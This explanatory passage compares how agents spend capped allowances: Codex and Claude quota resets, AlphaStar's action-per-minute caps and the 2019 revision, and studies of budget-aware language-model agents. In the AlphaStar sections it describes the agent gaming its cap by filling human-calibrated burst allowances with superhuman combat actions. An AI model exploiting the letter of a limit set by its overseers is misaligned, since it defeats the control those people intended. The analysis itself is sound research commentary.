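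Anthropic made a similar exception on October 30, 2026, when it dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left their weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). To prevent fraud and abuse, some newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic has verified them. Both companies thus let the individual customers who pay the most, and who have the largest allowances, use up a week's allowance in one stretch.

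A five-hour period in Codex starts with the user's first request, so someone who begins at 7 p.m. gets a fresh allowance at midnight. A user replying to Dimitry, in *ChatGPT Plus Codex limits penalize honest weekend open-source use*, suggests scheduling a trivial task for 5 p.m. to start the period early. The allowance then refreshes at 10 p.m., which gives the user nearly two full allowances for the evening. Any fixed window permits a double burst like this, but in Codex the user also chooses when the window begins.

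The same user proposes letting people carry unused five-hour allowance into the next period, once only and within the weekly limit. This would work much like a bucket that holds two periods' allowance. Everyone could openly use the double burst without scheduling dummy tasks. But the change would weaken the smoothing that OpenAI wants from the five-hour limit.

### Saved resets

In June 2026 OpenAI began letting Codex users save resets and choose when to use each one to refill their allowance. Every eligible user got one reset, and for two weeks Plus and Pro subscribers could earn up to three more by inviting friends (Siddiqui, 2026, *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends*). A subscriber could therefore collect four from the launch offers alone.

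According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, a reset brings the allowance back to 100% but never above it, so using one with half the allowance left wastes half its value. OpenAI sets the expiry date separately for each offer. Resets earned by referral expire by default 30 days after they reach the account, according to OpenAI's *Codex Referral Promotions*. Neither document states a general limit on how many resets a user can hold at once. In a post logged by Codex Resets' *Usage Limit Reset Tracker*, Sottiaux mentioned that some users had accumulated three. In *How banked reset works in Codex?*, 1_23 reported hearing of people with three to five.

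If a subscriber has k saved resets and a full weekly allowance of W, the largest burst is (k + 1)W. The subscriber uses up the allowance, applies a reset, and repeats until both the resets and the allowance run out. With four saved resets, the burst is five weeks' allowance. Woolf values one weekly allowance on the $100 plan at $25, so this burst would be worth $125, more than the monthly fee.

Good timing can add another W. Using a reset normally restarts the weekly period, so using one on Tuesday moves a refresh due that Friday to the following Tuesday. A subscriber who applies all the resets before Friday loses Friday's refresh. But a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance just before the scheduled refresh, takes that refresh, and only then applies the saved resets can spend (k + 2)W in one stretch, or six weeks' allowance if k is four.

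On the Pro plans, where only the weekly quota applies, this is slowed only by the agent's own speed and any other limits on the service. On Plus, the five-hour quota interrupts it, but a reset restores both allowances, so a subscriber in a hurry can use one whenever the five-hour allowance runs out. If F is the five-hour allowance, four resets give a burst of 5F, or 6F if a scheduled five-hour refresh falls in the middle. But each reset used this way restores only the part of the weekly allowance that the subscriber has used so far. To get the full 5W, the subscriber has to work through many five-hour periods.

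A reset moves the schedule, so its long-run value depends on when the subscriber uses it. Suppose the subscriber normally uses every weekly allowance in full. A reset applied d days into the week, with a fraction u of the allowance unused, brings all later refreshes forward by 7 − d days but discards the unused fraction. The net gain, in weekly allowances, is (1 − d/7) − u.

A subscriber who uses up a weekly allowance in one day gains 0.86 of an allowance from a reset. One who takes six days gains only 0.14, because the allowance was due to refresh the next day anyway. So subscribers gain more from a reset the faster they use their allowance, and those who use several allowances in a single day gain the most.

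The expiry of resets adds to the pressure. A subscriber can apply a reset by hand only if at least one of the allowances it covers has less than 80% left. If a reset expires at midnight tonight and the subscriber has 85% left in each allowance, they have to use more than five percentage points of one allowance before then or lose the reset. The refilled allowance then follows its own weekly schedule, so the subscriber has to start it by the deadline but doesn't have to use it up by then.

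OpenAI also sells resets to some Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*, these take effect immediately and can't be saved. That matters little to a subscriber who can buy one when needed. As long as OpenAI keeps offering resets to that account, the subscriber's bursts are limited by the price of resets rather than by how many they have saved.

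### Resets that arrive without warning

OpenAI also resets everyone's allowance from time to time, to make up for faults or to celebrate. Woolf counts six resets of the weekly quota between July 9 and July 17, 2026, two of them on July 10. OpenAI also gave 500,000 users a reset they could save for later on July 12, and gave one to everyone on July 13. By mid-July, Codex Resets had logged 35 resets, an average of 8.9 days apart, with a longest gap of nearly 68 days.

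The practice continued in the autumn, when Sottiaux promised either an improvement or a reset every day for 28 days. Codex Resets' *Tibo’s 28-day Codex challenge* lists five general resets and one that could be saved for later between October 6 and October 17.

An unannounced reset works like a random expiry date for saved allowance, because it returns the allowance to 100% whether the user had 5% left or 95%. OpenAI reset the quota on five of the nine days from July 9 to July 17. If each day had an independent five-in-nine chance of a reset, allowance saved today would still be available after two days only about a fifth of the time. A user who spends allowance whenever it is worth more now than later would then spend it on almost any use.

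Woolf describes this effect. Most of the July resets came when at least half of Woolf's weekly allowance was left, and Woolf began hurrying to think up new projects to use it before the next reset. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Woolf also considered using up the whole quota on the older model, betting that OpenAI would mark the release with a reset. Woolf decided against it, but OpenAI did reset the quota. This is one person's account, but every subscriber who expected another reset had the same incentive.

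Woolf felt that a reset with half the allowance left wasted about $12. The formula above gives a smaller loss, because the next allowance also comes sooner. With half left at the July 14 reset, four days after the previous one, a subscriber who always uses the full quota would lose about 0.07 of a weekly allowance, or less than $2 on the $100 plan. With half left at the July 15 reset, a day later, the same subscriber would gain 0.36 of an allowance. Someone who uses the allowance at an even pace neither gains nor loses, whichever day the reset comes. The losers are subscribers who have saved most of their allowance for the end of the week.

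Saved resets avoid this problem. A general reset doesn't use them up, and they keep their original expiry dates. A user who wants a reserve for emergencies is therefore better off keeping the resets and using the weekly allowance freely. In *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, a forum thread about the launch, one user recalled an earlier complaint about resets whose timing people couldn't control.

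Anthropic assigns each account a fixed day and time for its weekly usage limit to reset. The reset time doesn't depend on when the subscriber starts work, so subscribers can't move it to suit a deadline.

### Who does the saving

In these cases, people decide when to save and when to spend, while the agent does the work they give it. Woolf set phone reminders for the end of each quota period and kept a browser window open to watch the remaining allowance. These cases show how people respond to quotas, but they don't establish that an agent would plan the same way. That depends on the agent's ability to budget.

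OpenAI allows one partial exception. A user can turn on a setting in the desktop app that lets Codex apply a saved reset itself when asked, once the main five-hour or weekly allowance has fallen to 10% or less. This limit is stricter than the 80% threshold for people, and it stops the agent from wasting a reset on an allowance that is nearly full. OpenAI advises users who find a reset unexpectedly gone to check the conversation for a request or confirmation, which suggests that a person normally approves each use. If a user gave that approval in advance for a long job, Codex could use several saved resets in one night, while nobody was awake to decide whether the work justified them.

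## AlphaStar and the cap on its actions per minute

AlphaStar, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, timed its own actions, whereas people decided when to save and when to spend under the subscription quotas. Its matches against professional players in December 2018 are the best-documented case of a trained agent acting in bursts under a cap.

In StarCraft II, two players usually compete. Each starts with a base and a few workers, which gather resources. Players spend the resources on more workers, buildings and fighting units, and win by destroying all the opponent's buildings. There are no turns, so a player has to run an economy and direct battles at the same time. Good control of units can make up for a smaller army.

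Players measure their speed in actions per minute (APM). Professionals take more than 300, according to Scientific American. Many of these actions achieve little, because players often repeat a command or flick between groups of units for no clear purpose, which is called spam clicking. Speed alone doesn't win games. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) points out that earlier programs took thousands of actions a minute and still played far below professional level.

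### The cap in the December 2018 matches

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. It then had many versions of AlphaStar play one another and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to make winning more likely. AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, and all five against Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. The game has three races, or sides, and TLO was not playing his usual one, so MaNa was the harder test.

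DeepMind capped the number of actions AlphaStar could take in four time windows at once. It based the caps on statistics from human play, allowing for both professionals' average speed and their bursts at busy moments. The software discarded any actions over the caps.

| Window | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the window | Actions at a steady 300 APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 | 25 |
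| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 | 75 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 | 150 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 | 300 |

AlphaStar could average up to five actions a second over a minute, but up to ten a second over five seconds. Within those five seconds, only the speed of the game and of the program itself limited how fast it could act. The game advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds. At one action per step, AlphaStar could have taken its 50 actions in 2.25 seconds, a rate of about 1,330 actions per minute. If the limits used sliding windows, it could have started another 50 as soon as the first actions were more than five seconds old, reaching 100 actions in a little over seven seconds. The 15-second limit would then have stopped it until 15 seconds after its first action.

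Viewers noticed AlphaStar's speed, which Irpan reports sometimes reached 900 or even 1,500 APM, far faster than any person had played. These bursts could have complied with DeepMind's limits, which didn't cover periods shorter than five seconds. The game's own counter also counts some actions more than once, so it could show a higher number than DeepMind's limiter counted.

### How AlphaStar chose when to act

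Along with each action, AlphaStar chose how many game steps to wait before it next observed the game. It first learned these waits from human games, so it initially acted at roughly human rates. Reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten the waits. DeepMind's 2019 announcement of the results, *AlphaStar*, gives an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observation and action.

Training could produce bursts without anyone programming them. Most versions of AlphaStar were rewarded only for winning. If an extra action in battle did more to win games than an extra action at a quiet moment, training would favour short waits between actions in battle. It could also favour longer waits beforehand if they left more actions for the battle.

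That makes saving up actions possible, but an agent may also wait for other reasons. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, explained that AlphaStar could save the game's money for an expensive purchase by choosing to do nothing for several steps. An agent doing this would pause even without a cap.

It's also unclear how well AlphaStar could track the number of actions it had left under the cap. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs to a later version, and that number isn't among them. The network had a memory that covered its past actions, so it could in principle have learned to keep count.

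### What the replays contain

StarCraft II can save a replay, which lists every command the players gave in a game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) used replays to measure speed over five-second intervals. It was written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI.

AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game. It averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds came to 495 APM, or about 41 actions. MaNa's fastest five seconds came to 615 APM, or about 51 actions, which would have broken AlphaStar's limit.

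But the two peaks consisted of very different actions. MaNa's came early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifted others off the ground with a special ability, all while keeping production going at its own base.

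Korzekwa examined 15 replays of games between professionals to find out how fast people act in battle. Outside battle, the players' peak APM over five seconds often reached 550 to 600. In battle, the peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. The highest ones included repeated clicks or orders for new units, and Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM through combat orders alone. One player won a game with a combat peak of 215 APM.

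AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 APM or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of battle, and six in which it averaged more than 500 APM for more than five seconds. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the matches.

The measurements are rough. Korzekwa, who isn't an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as battle, and the software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the intervals are only five seconds long. But the gap between the typical human range and AlphaStar's peaks is large enough that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

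DeepMind's cap worked as written but didn't keep AlphaStar to human speed in battle. DeepMind had based the cap on peak human rates, which people reach mostly through repetitive actions. When the top professional Serral reached 600 APM for ten seconds, about a third of his actions came from holding down a key to order new units. AlphaStar could use the same allowance for precise combat orders, because the limiter counted all actions alike. This was gaming the cap even if AlphaStar had learned nothing about it, since gaming a cap doesn't require intent.

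### Did AlphaStar save actions for battles?

Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" for critical moments. If so, AlphaStar learned in training to save up actions. The replays show that it acted in bursts when bursts mattered, but not that it held back earlier actions for those bursts.

AlphaStar had little need to save up actions. Suppose an agent takes a steady 180 actions a minute, AlphaStar's average in the second game, until a battle begins. It takes 30 actions in the 10 seconds before the battle, leaving 70 under the 15-second limit. It takes 75 in the 25 seconds before the battle, leaving 85 under the 30-second limit, and 165 in the 55 seconds before, leaving 135 under the one-minute limit. So it can take the full 50 actions in the first five seconds of the battle, just as it could if it had been idle beforehand.

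An agent's earlier actions would reduce that first burst only if it had been averaging more than about 260 APM. For a burst of 100 actions over 15 seconds, the threshold is 240. AlphaStar's average of 180 is below both, but the margin is approximate because that average comes from Korzekwa's software and the thresholds use DeepMind's way of counting. At anything like that pace, AlphaStar could have made every burst that the shorter windows allowed without deliberately saving actions for it.

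AlphaStar also couldn't save actions for long, because no window was longer than 60 seconds. If it did very little in the first five minutes of a game, it gained no extra actions for a battle in the tenth minute. Comparing its low average over a whole game with its peaks can give the false impression that it saved actions early in the game to use much later.

A simpler explanation is that more actions are useful in battle. Units move, take damage and come within range of one another several times a second, and each change may require a new order. An agent that acted whenever an action was useful, and ignored its allowance, would also be fastest in battle. The human pattern is different because people find precise orders harder to give than repeated ones, whereas AlphaStar could order one particular unit as easily as it could repeat a command.

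To show that AlphaStar saved actions for battles, rather than simply acting faster when there was more to do, someone would have to find it passing up useful actions in the minute before a battle. Comparing an agent trained with the cap to one trained without it could provide that evidence. If the capped agent was slower than the uncapped one just before battles, but not at other quiet times, it would probably be saving actions. Korzekwa sampled the fastest moments of each game, so that sample can't show whether AlphaStar was saving.

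### Spam clicking, precision and the view of the map

In a blog post criticising the matches, Aleksi Pietikäinen attributed the bursts to spam clicking, which AlphaStar had picked up by imitating human games. He argued that under a tight cap, these useless clicks would have used up so much of the allowance that AlphaStar couldn't learn to play well, so DeepMind had to set the cap high, which left room for superhuman bursts of useful actions.

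Some of this fits what DeepMind has acknowledged. Oriol Vinyals, who also led the project, said that AlphaStar often repeated move commands needlessly, and that early versions trained with very low APM didn't learn detailed control of units in battle at all. But he said the limits were based on human statistics, and he did not mention raising them to make room for spam.

Spam can't account for what happened in the battles, even if Pietikäinen is right about why the cap was so loose. A wasted click gives no advantage, so the more AlphaStar spammed, the less its high APM would have helped it. Korzekwa found no spam clicking in its combat peaks, so AlphaStar had learned to fill its bursts with useful actions, or at least to leave out useless ones when fighting.

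AlphaStar also had advantages other than speed. It sent its orders directly to the game, so it never misplaced a click or pressed the wrong key. In the ten games it won, it could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a person sees about one screen at a time and has to keep moving the view.

AlphaStar combined these advantages in its fourth game against MaNa. It had built many Stalkers, units that can jump short distances, and MaNa had built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar gradually destroyed the Immortals and won. Irpan describes it controlling three groups of Stalkers at once as they attacked MaNa's army and withdrew. Even a person who could give 500 orders a minute would have struggled to do this, because the orders had to go to specific units in several places.

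The advantages reinforce one another, so it's hard to say how much of the result came from speed. In a live game in January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map. It may have lost because it no longer had the wide view, but one game isn't enough to rule out other causes. This version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that beat him in December. MaNa also found a flaw that had little to do with clicking. When he harassed its base with a few units, AlphaStar repeatedly pulled its army back instead of attacking.

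### DeepMind's replies

DeepMind argued in its announcement that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than a higher click rate, faster reactions or its view of the map. It reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM across the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These figures are higher than Korzekwa's, which cover one game and come from software that leaves out camera movements. In both sources, AlphaStar's average is about 70% of MaNa's.

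A lower average number of actions per minute is weak evidence about speed in battle, since an agent can be slow for most of a game and still act faster than its opponent during the few seconds that decide it. The comparison with TLO is even weaker evidence, because his keyboard settings generated many actions that did nothing.

DeepMind also compared two newly trained versions, one that saw the whole map and one that had to move a camera. Both reached about the same level, which suggests that the wide view wasn't essential. Settling the argument about speed would require a comparison of versions with different limits on their actions, which the announcement doesn't include.

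On January 29, five days after publishing the announcement, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. It also explained the problem with TLO's figure there. DeepMind thus conceded the critics' point about bursts, but not that the bursts had won the games.

TLO partly defended the cap, arguing that if AlphaStar used up its actions on rapid control in one place, it might leave itself vulnerable elsewhere. Any cap creates this trade-off, but it was mild here because a full five-second burst used only 50 of the 300 actions available in a minute, and AlphaStar could act freely again soon afterwards.

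Irpan was less troubled by the speed than many viewers were, because deciding when to attack and when to retreat is difficult. Irpan thought people were angry because DeepMind had implied that AlphaStar would play within human limits. Irpan suggested tightening the cap and perhaps adding a cap over a window of about one second. If AlphaStar relied too heavily on fast control of Stalkers, a tighter cap should force it to learn something else.

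### The revised cap of 2019

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's developer, announced that a new version of AlphaStar would play on Blizzard's online service, Battle.net. It played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. This version could play all three races and had to move a camera. It also had a new cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window.

The table compares the two caps, assuming sliding windows and at most one action per game step.

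| Period | Most actions, December 2018 | Most actions, 2019 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 22 | 22 | None |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 | 56% |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 | 34% |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 | 18% |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 | 12% |

DeepMind cut the number of actions AlphaStar could take in five seconds by more than half, but cut its sustained rate by only 12%. Under the old cap, AlphaStar could act twice as fast over five seconds as over a minute. Under the new cap, the two rates are the same, so an agent that has been idle for a minute can do no more in the next five seconds than one that has been idle for five seconds. AlphaStar can still act in bursts within a single second, because DeepMind didn't adopt a window as short as Irpan had suggested.

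These percentages are rough because the counting rules differ. The new cap does not count duplicate actions, so AlphaStar could repeat a command without using up its allowance. If it did so often, the real reduction may have been smaller than the table shows.

Vinyals and colleagues compared the new version's speed with that of human players on Battle.net. The table gives effective actions per minute (EPM), the game's own count, which is meant to exclude actions with no effect. The high figure is the 99.9th percentile, the speed that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

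| Race | AlphaStar: average | Humans: average | AlphaStar: high | Humans: high | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than the human players, but its peaks were much lower. In December, it had been slower than the humans on average but faster in battle. If ineffective actions are counted too, the human averages are higher than AlphaStar's, because people waste more of their clicks.

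AlphaStar's peaks, as the game counts them, are higher than its limit of 264 actions a minute seems to allow. Part of the gap may arise because the limit doesn't count repeated actions, and part because the game may have measured peaks over less than five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between their count and the game's is difficult.

The human peaks need the same caution as the ones DeepMind used to set its first cap. A Zerg player can order many units at once by holding down a key, and Korzekwa notes that a suitably configured computer can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute. A maximum of 4,166 EPM is therefore a poor measure of how fast a person can direct a battle. To establish that AlphaStar fought at human speed, DeepMind would have had to compare its action rate during combat with that of human players during combat.

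The best evidence on AlphaStar's speed in combat comes from replays published by players who believed they had faced it. In the replays Korzekwa looked at, its speed peaked at about 380 APM, and the peaks didn't occur in battle. Korzekwa examined these replays less thoroughly than the earlier ones, and the players may have misidentified some opponents. Still, 380 APM is far below the combat peaks in December, which were nearly 500 or higher. TLO, who had advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, wrote that the new version's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman.

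The new version of AlphaStar could beat most very good players without the burst speeds of December. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region. It won 61 of 90 games in its final evaluation.

The ratings don't show how much the tighter cap weakened AlphaStar, because too much else changed between versions. DeepMind had estimated the versions that beat MaNa at close to 7,000, higher than any of the 2019 ratings, but that estimate came from an internal scale, for agents that played one race on one map and could see the whole map at once. The 2019 version also trained for 44 days instead of 14, and against a different mix of opponents.

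### Training under different caps

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps, ranging from zero to twice the 2019 limit, and one agent with no cap. They rated each agent using Elo, a system developed for chess in which a larger rating gap means the stronger player should win more often. A program that never acts has a rating of zero.

The middle column of the table assumes that they scaled the limit of 22 actions in five seconds in proportion.

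| Cap compared with the 2019 limit | Actions in five seconds | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | About 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,392 |

Very tight caps made the agents weaker. Cutting the limit to a tenth lowered the agent's rating by 395 points. The paper gives two formulas for converting a rating gap into a chance of winning. The agent with the full limit should beat the more limited one in 73% or 84% of games, depending on the formula.

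Yet even the agent limited to about two actions in five seconds reached a rating of 1,145, well above the 603 of the game's built-in "elite" opponent. It also beat the 936 of an agent trained only to imitate people, without reinforcement learning. An agent can evidently achieve a good deal with few actions if it has learned to choose them well.

Halving the limit made almost no difference to the agents' ratings. Each rating came from 11,000 games, and chance could easily produce the four-point gap between them. Repeating the training might well produce a larger gap. Over this range, the agents seem to have had more actions than they could use well.

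The lower ratings under looser caps are more surprising. An agent can always act less often than its cap allows, so loosening the cap can't make the best possible strategy worse. The drop must therefore come from what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have spent their training refining their control of units in battle instead of learning varied strategies. That fits Irpan's suspicion that fast control could be a crutch.

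This explanation also limits how far the result applies. The agents trained for a fixed number of steps, and the ones with looser caps might have caught up if they had trained much longer. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an operator loosened the cap on an agent that had already finished training.

A separate test comes closer to that case. The researchers took the agent that had only imitated people and, without retraining it, had it play against itself under various limits. Their standard limit did not affect its performance, so an agent that copies human habits apparently doesn't need more than 22 distinct actions in five seconds. This may also help explain the flat stretch between 50% and 100%, because the agents in the main experiment started from human play and were penalized during training for departing from it. An agent without that restraint might use many more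 of the actions a loose cap allows.

The researchers simplified the main experiment to make it practical to run. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map and trained for less time than the final AlphaStar. They also trained without exploiters, opponents that DeepMind used to find weaknesses in its agents. In another test, adding exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a slightly larger gain than the one from raising the cap from 10% to 25%. The ratings come from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they don't directly measure how well each agent would do against people.

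The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the average rate from the effect of burst size. Every cap applied to a five-second window, so doubling the limit doubled both. The agent at 10% may have done badly because it had too few actions over the whole game, because it couldn't act quickly enough in battle, or both. A different experiment could hold the average at 264 actions a minute and change only the window, for example by allowing 22 actions in five seconds, 66 in fifteen or 264 in sixty. If the agents with longer windows won more often, the extra wins would measure how much bursts help.

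Raising the limit from 50% to 100% let the agents take 22 actions in five seconds instead of 11 and also doubled the average rate they were allowed, but it gained only four points. A larger burst alone probably wouldn't have gained much more, unless the higher average was holding the agents back, so the larger burst seems to have been worth very little in this setting. The December cap allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and the experiment's closest equivalent, a limit of 44, produced a weaker agent. But that agent played other programs, which don't have the difficulty a human would have in keeping up with it.

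## How language-model agents spend a limited budget

AlphaStar trained under its cap, so it could adapt to the limit over many games. A language-model agent usually works under a limit that someone set after the model was trained. It may lack information about what the limit is or how much of it is left. Researchers have tested how well such agents manage with a fixed number of tool calls, tokens or dollars. Budget awareness is an agent's ability to track what it has left and judge whether it can still finish the task.

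Almost all of this research uses total budgets that don't refill, so it measures how well agents ration an allowance. To save up for a burst, an agent would need that skill, but it would also have to wait for more allowance to arrive.

### Search agents that stop early

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents a search engine and a web page reader, each with its own budget. The agents answered the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a test that requires persistent searching. The basic agents had no running count of their calls.

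With Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the limit from 30 calls per tool to 100 hardly changed what the agent did. It averaged 13.8 searches per question under the lower limit and 14.2 under the higher one, and no run reached the 100-call limit. The agent stopped when it had an answer that seemed good enough or when it judged it was stuck, even though most of its budget remained.

Liu and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, which inserts a line after every tool result showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. With the tracker and only 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent with 100 calls per tool. It made 40% fewer searches, and its cost fell from 9.9 cents a question to 6.8.

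The tenfold difference in budget overstates the saving, because the basic agent left most of its 100 calls unused. The agent with the tracker did as well with 8.5 searches as the basic agent did with 14.2. When both agents had a limit of 10 calls, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% but also raised spending by about 30%.

The tracker counts the budget and also includes instructions on how to spend it at each level. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three queries that are more precise. Below 30% it should send one at a time, and below 10% it should make a call only if it has to. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from that of the count. Under this advice, the agent would also spend fastest at the start, which is the opposite of saving up for a late burst.

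The tracker helped most where the limit was cutting runs short. On 500 programming tasks with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls per task either way. With an average that close to the limit, many runs must have reached or nearly reached it. An agent that knows it is near the limit can presumably submit a fix in time.

On customer-service conversations, the basic Gemini 2.5 Flash agent averaged fewer than seven calls per task, so it did equally well with a limit of 30 or 50. With the limit at 50, the tracker raised the success rate from 59.0% to 63.2% and added only about a quarter of a call per task. The tracker's advice about choosing calls probably helped more here than its call count did.

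Liu and colleagues also built BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent keeps a checklist of steps and records how much of the budget each one used. When it proposes an answer, the model checks it against every condition in the question. The model then accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries a different one, depending partly on the remaining budget. After accepting an answer, BATS uses any remaining budget on new attempts, and a model then chooses among the answers.

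With a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%, but it made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. When it stopped at the first answer it accepted, its accuracy was 18.7%. BATS was more cost-efficient than the simpler method of running several agents in parallel and taking the most common answer. On a Chinese version of the test, BATS exceeded 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question, while the parallel agents needed more than 50 cents for a similar result.

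### Estimating the cost of finishing

A counter shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but not how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can estimate what they will need, using GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The agents solved Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, answered search questions, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse, ordering stock over 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space.

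Each agent first did its task without a budget limit, while the researchers recorded every step and the resources it used. They then gave the same model the record up to a certain turn, with a summary of the resources used so far, and asked how much more the task would take. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. The researchers repeated this for every turn except the last and compared each estimate with what the agent had gone on to use. This produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each model in each environment.

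Replaying the record separates the resources used for estimating from those used for the task. But the agents never had to act on their estimates, and an agent that forecasts its resource use well could still spend its budget badly.

A range scores only if it contains the true figure, and narrower ranges score higher. If the agent needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, and a range of 1,050 to 1,200 scores zero. On successful runs, the ranges contained the true figure less than 40% of the time in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. The best result was 50%, for Gemini in the warehouse.

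In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were generally more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple projection that multiplies the average amount used per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually estimated storage use better than the projection did, especially early on. For money, the projection was often as good or better. An operator may therefore forecast an agent's spending more accurately with this projection than by asking the agent.

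Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at estimating how much of the budget it would use. On the search questions, Opus had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet's success rate was 71.1%, and its ranges contained the true figure 36.5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They describe this figure as relating different pairs of measures in different places, so it is only a rough guide. In their published results for the three environments with a success rate, the correlation between task success and how often the ranges were right is about 0.44. Leaving out Qwen, which had the lowest success rate in all three, reduces it to roughly zero. A weak model is therefore likely to estimate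 badly, but among the four stronger models, task success did not predict how often the ranges were right.

### Giving up in time

Even these flawed estimates could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the software stopped each run at the model's first estimate of "impossible". The table gives false alarms as the share of all estimates made during successful runs that were "impossible".

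| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask for an estimate at every turn, so the net benefit would be smaller.

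The savings can be this large even though the models recognise failure late, because a single alarm stops a run and a long run gives the model many chances to raise one. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on the programming tasks, and close to zero on the search questions, where most models finished within a few turns.

Training improved some of these skills much more than others. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, to make estimates for Sokoban. Training on examples alone raised its accuracy at predicting whether the task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it estimated improved less, containing the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after training on examples and then reinforcement learning.

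Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Trained models that were moved from Sokoban to the search questions, or the other way round, kept only 17% to 36% of their scores. Training could work well within a single environment. A model trained on the warehouse gave ranges for its spending that were right 78.5% of the time, so an agent that does similar work every day might learn to predict its spending quite accurately.

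### Planning under a budget

Two methods from 2026 leave the main model unchanged and add software that controls its spending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pay a different price for each tool. In each of 765 tasks, the agent had 50 units of money and a choice of 20 tools. Prices were drawn at random between 5 and 50 units per call, so an average call cost more than half the budget.

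Showing the agents the prices and their spending so far didn't keep them within the budget. GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. They often retried failed calls or explored without making progress.

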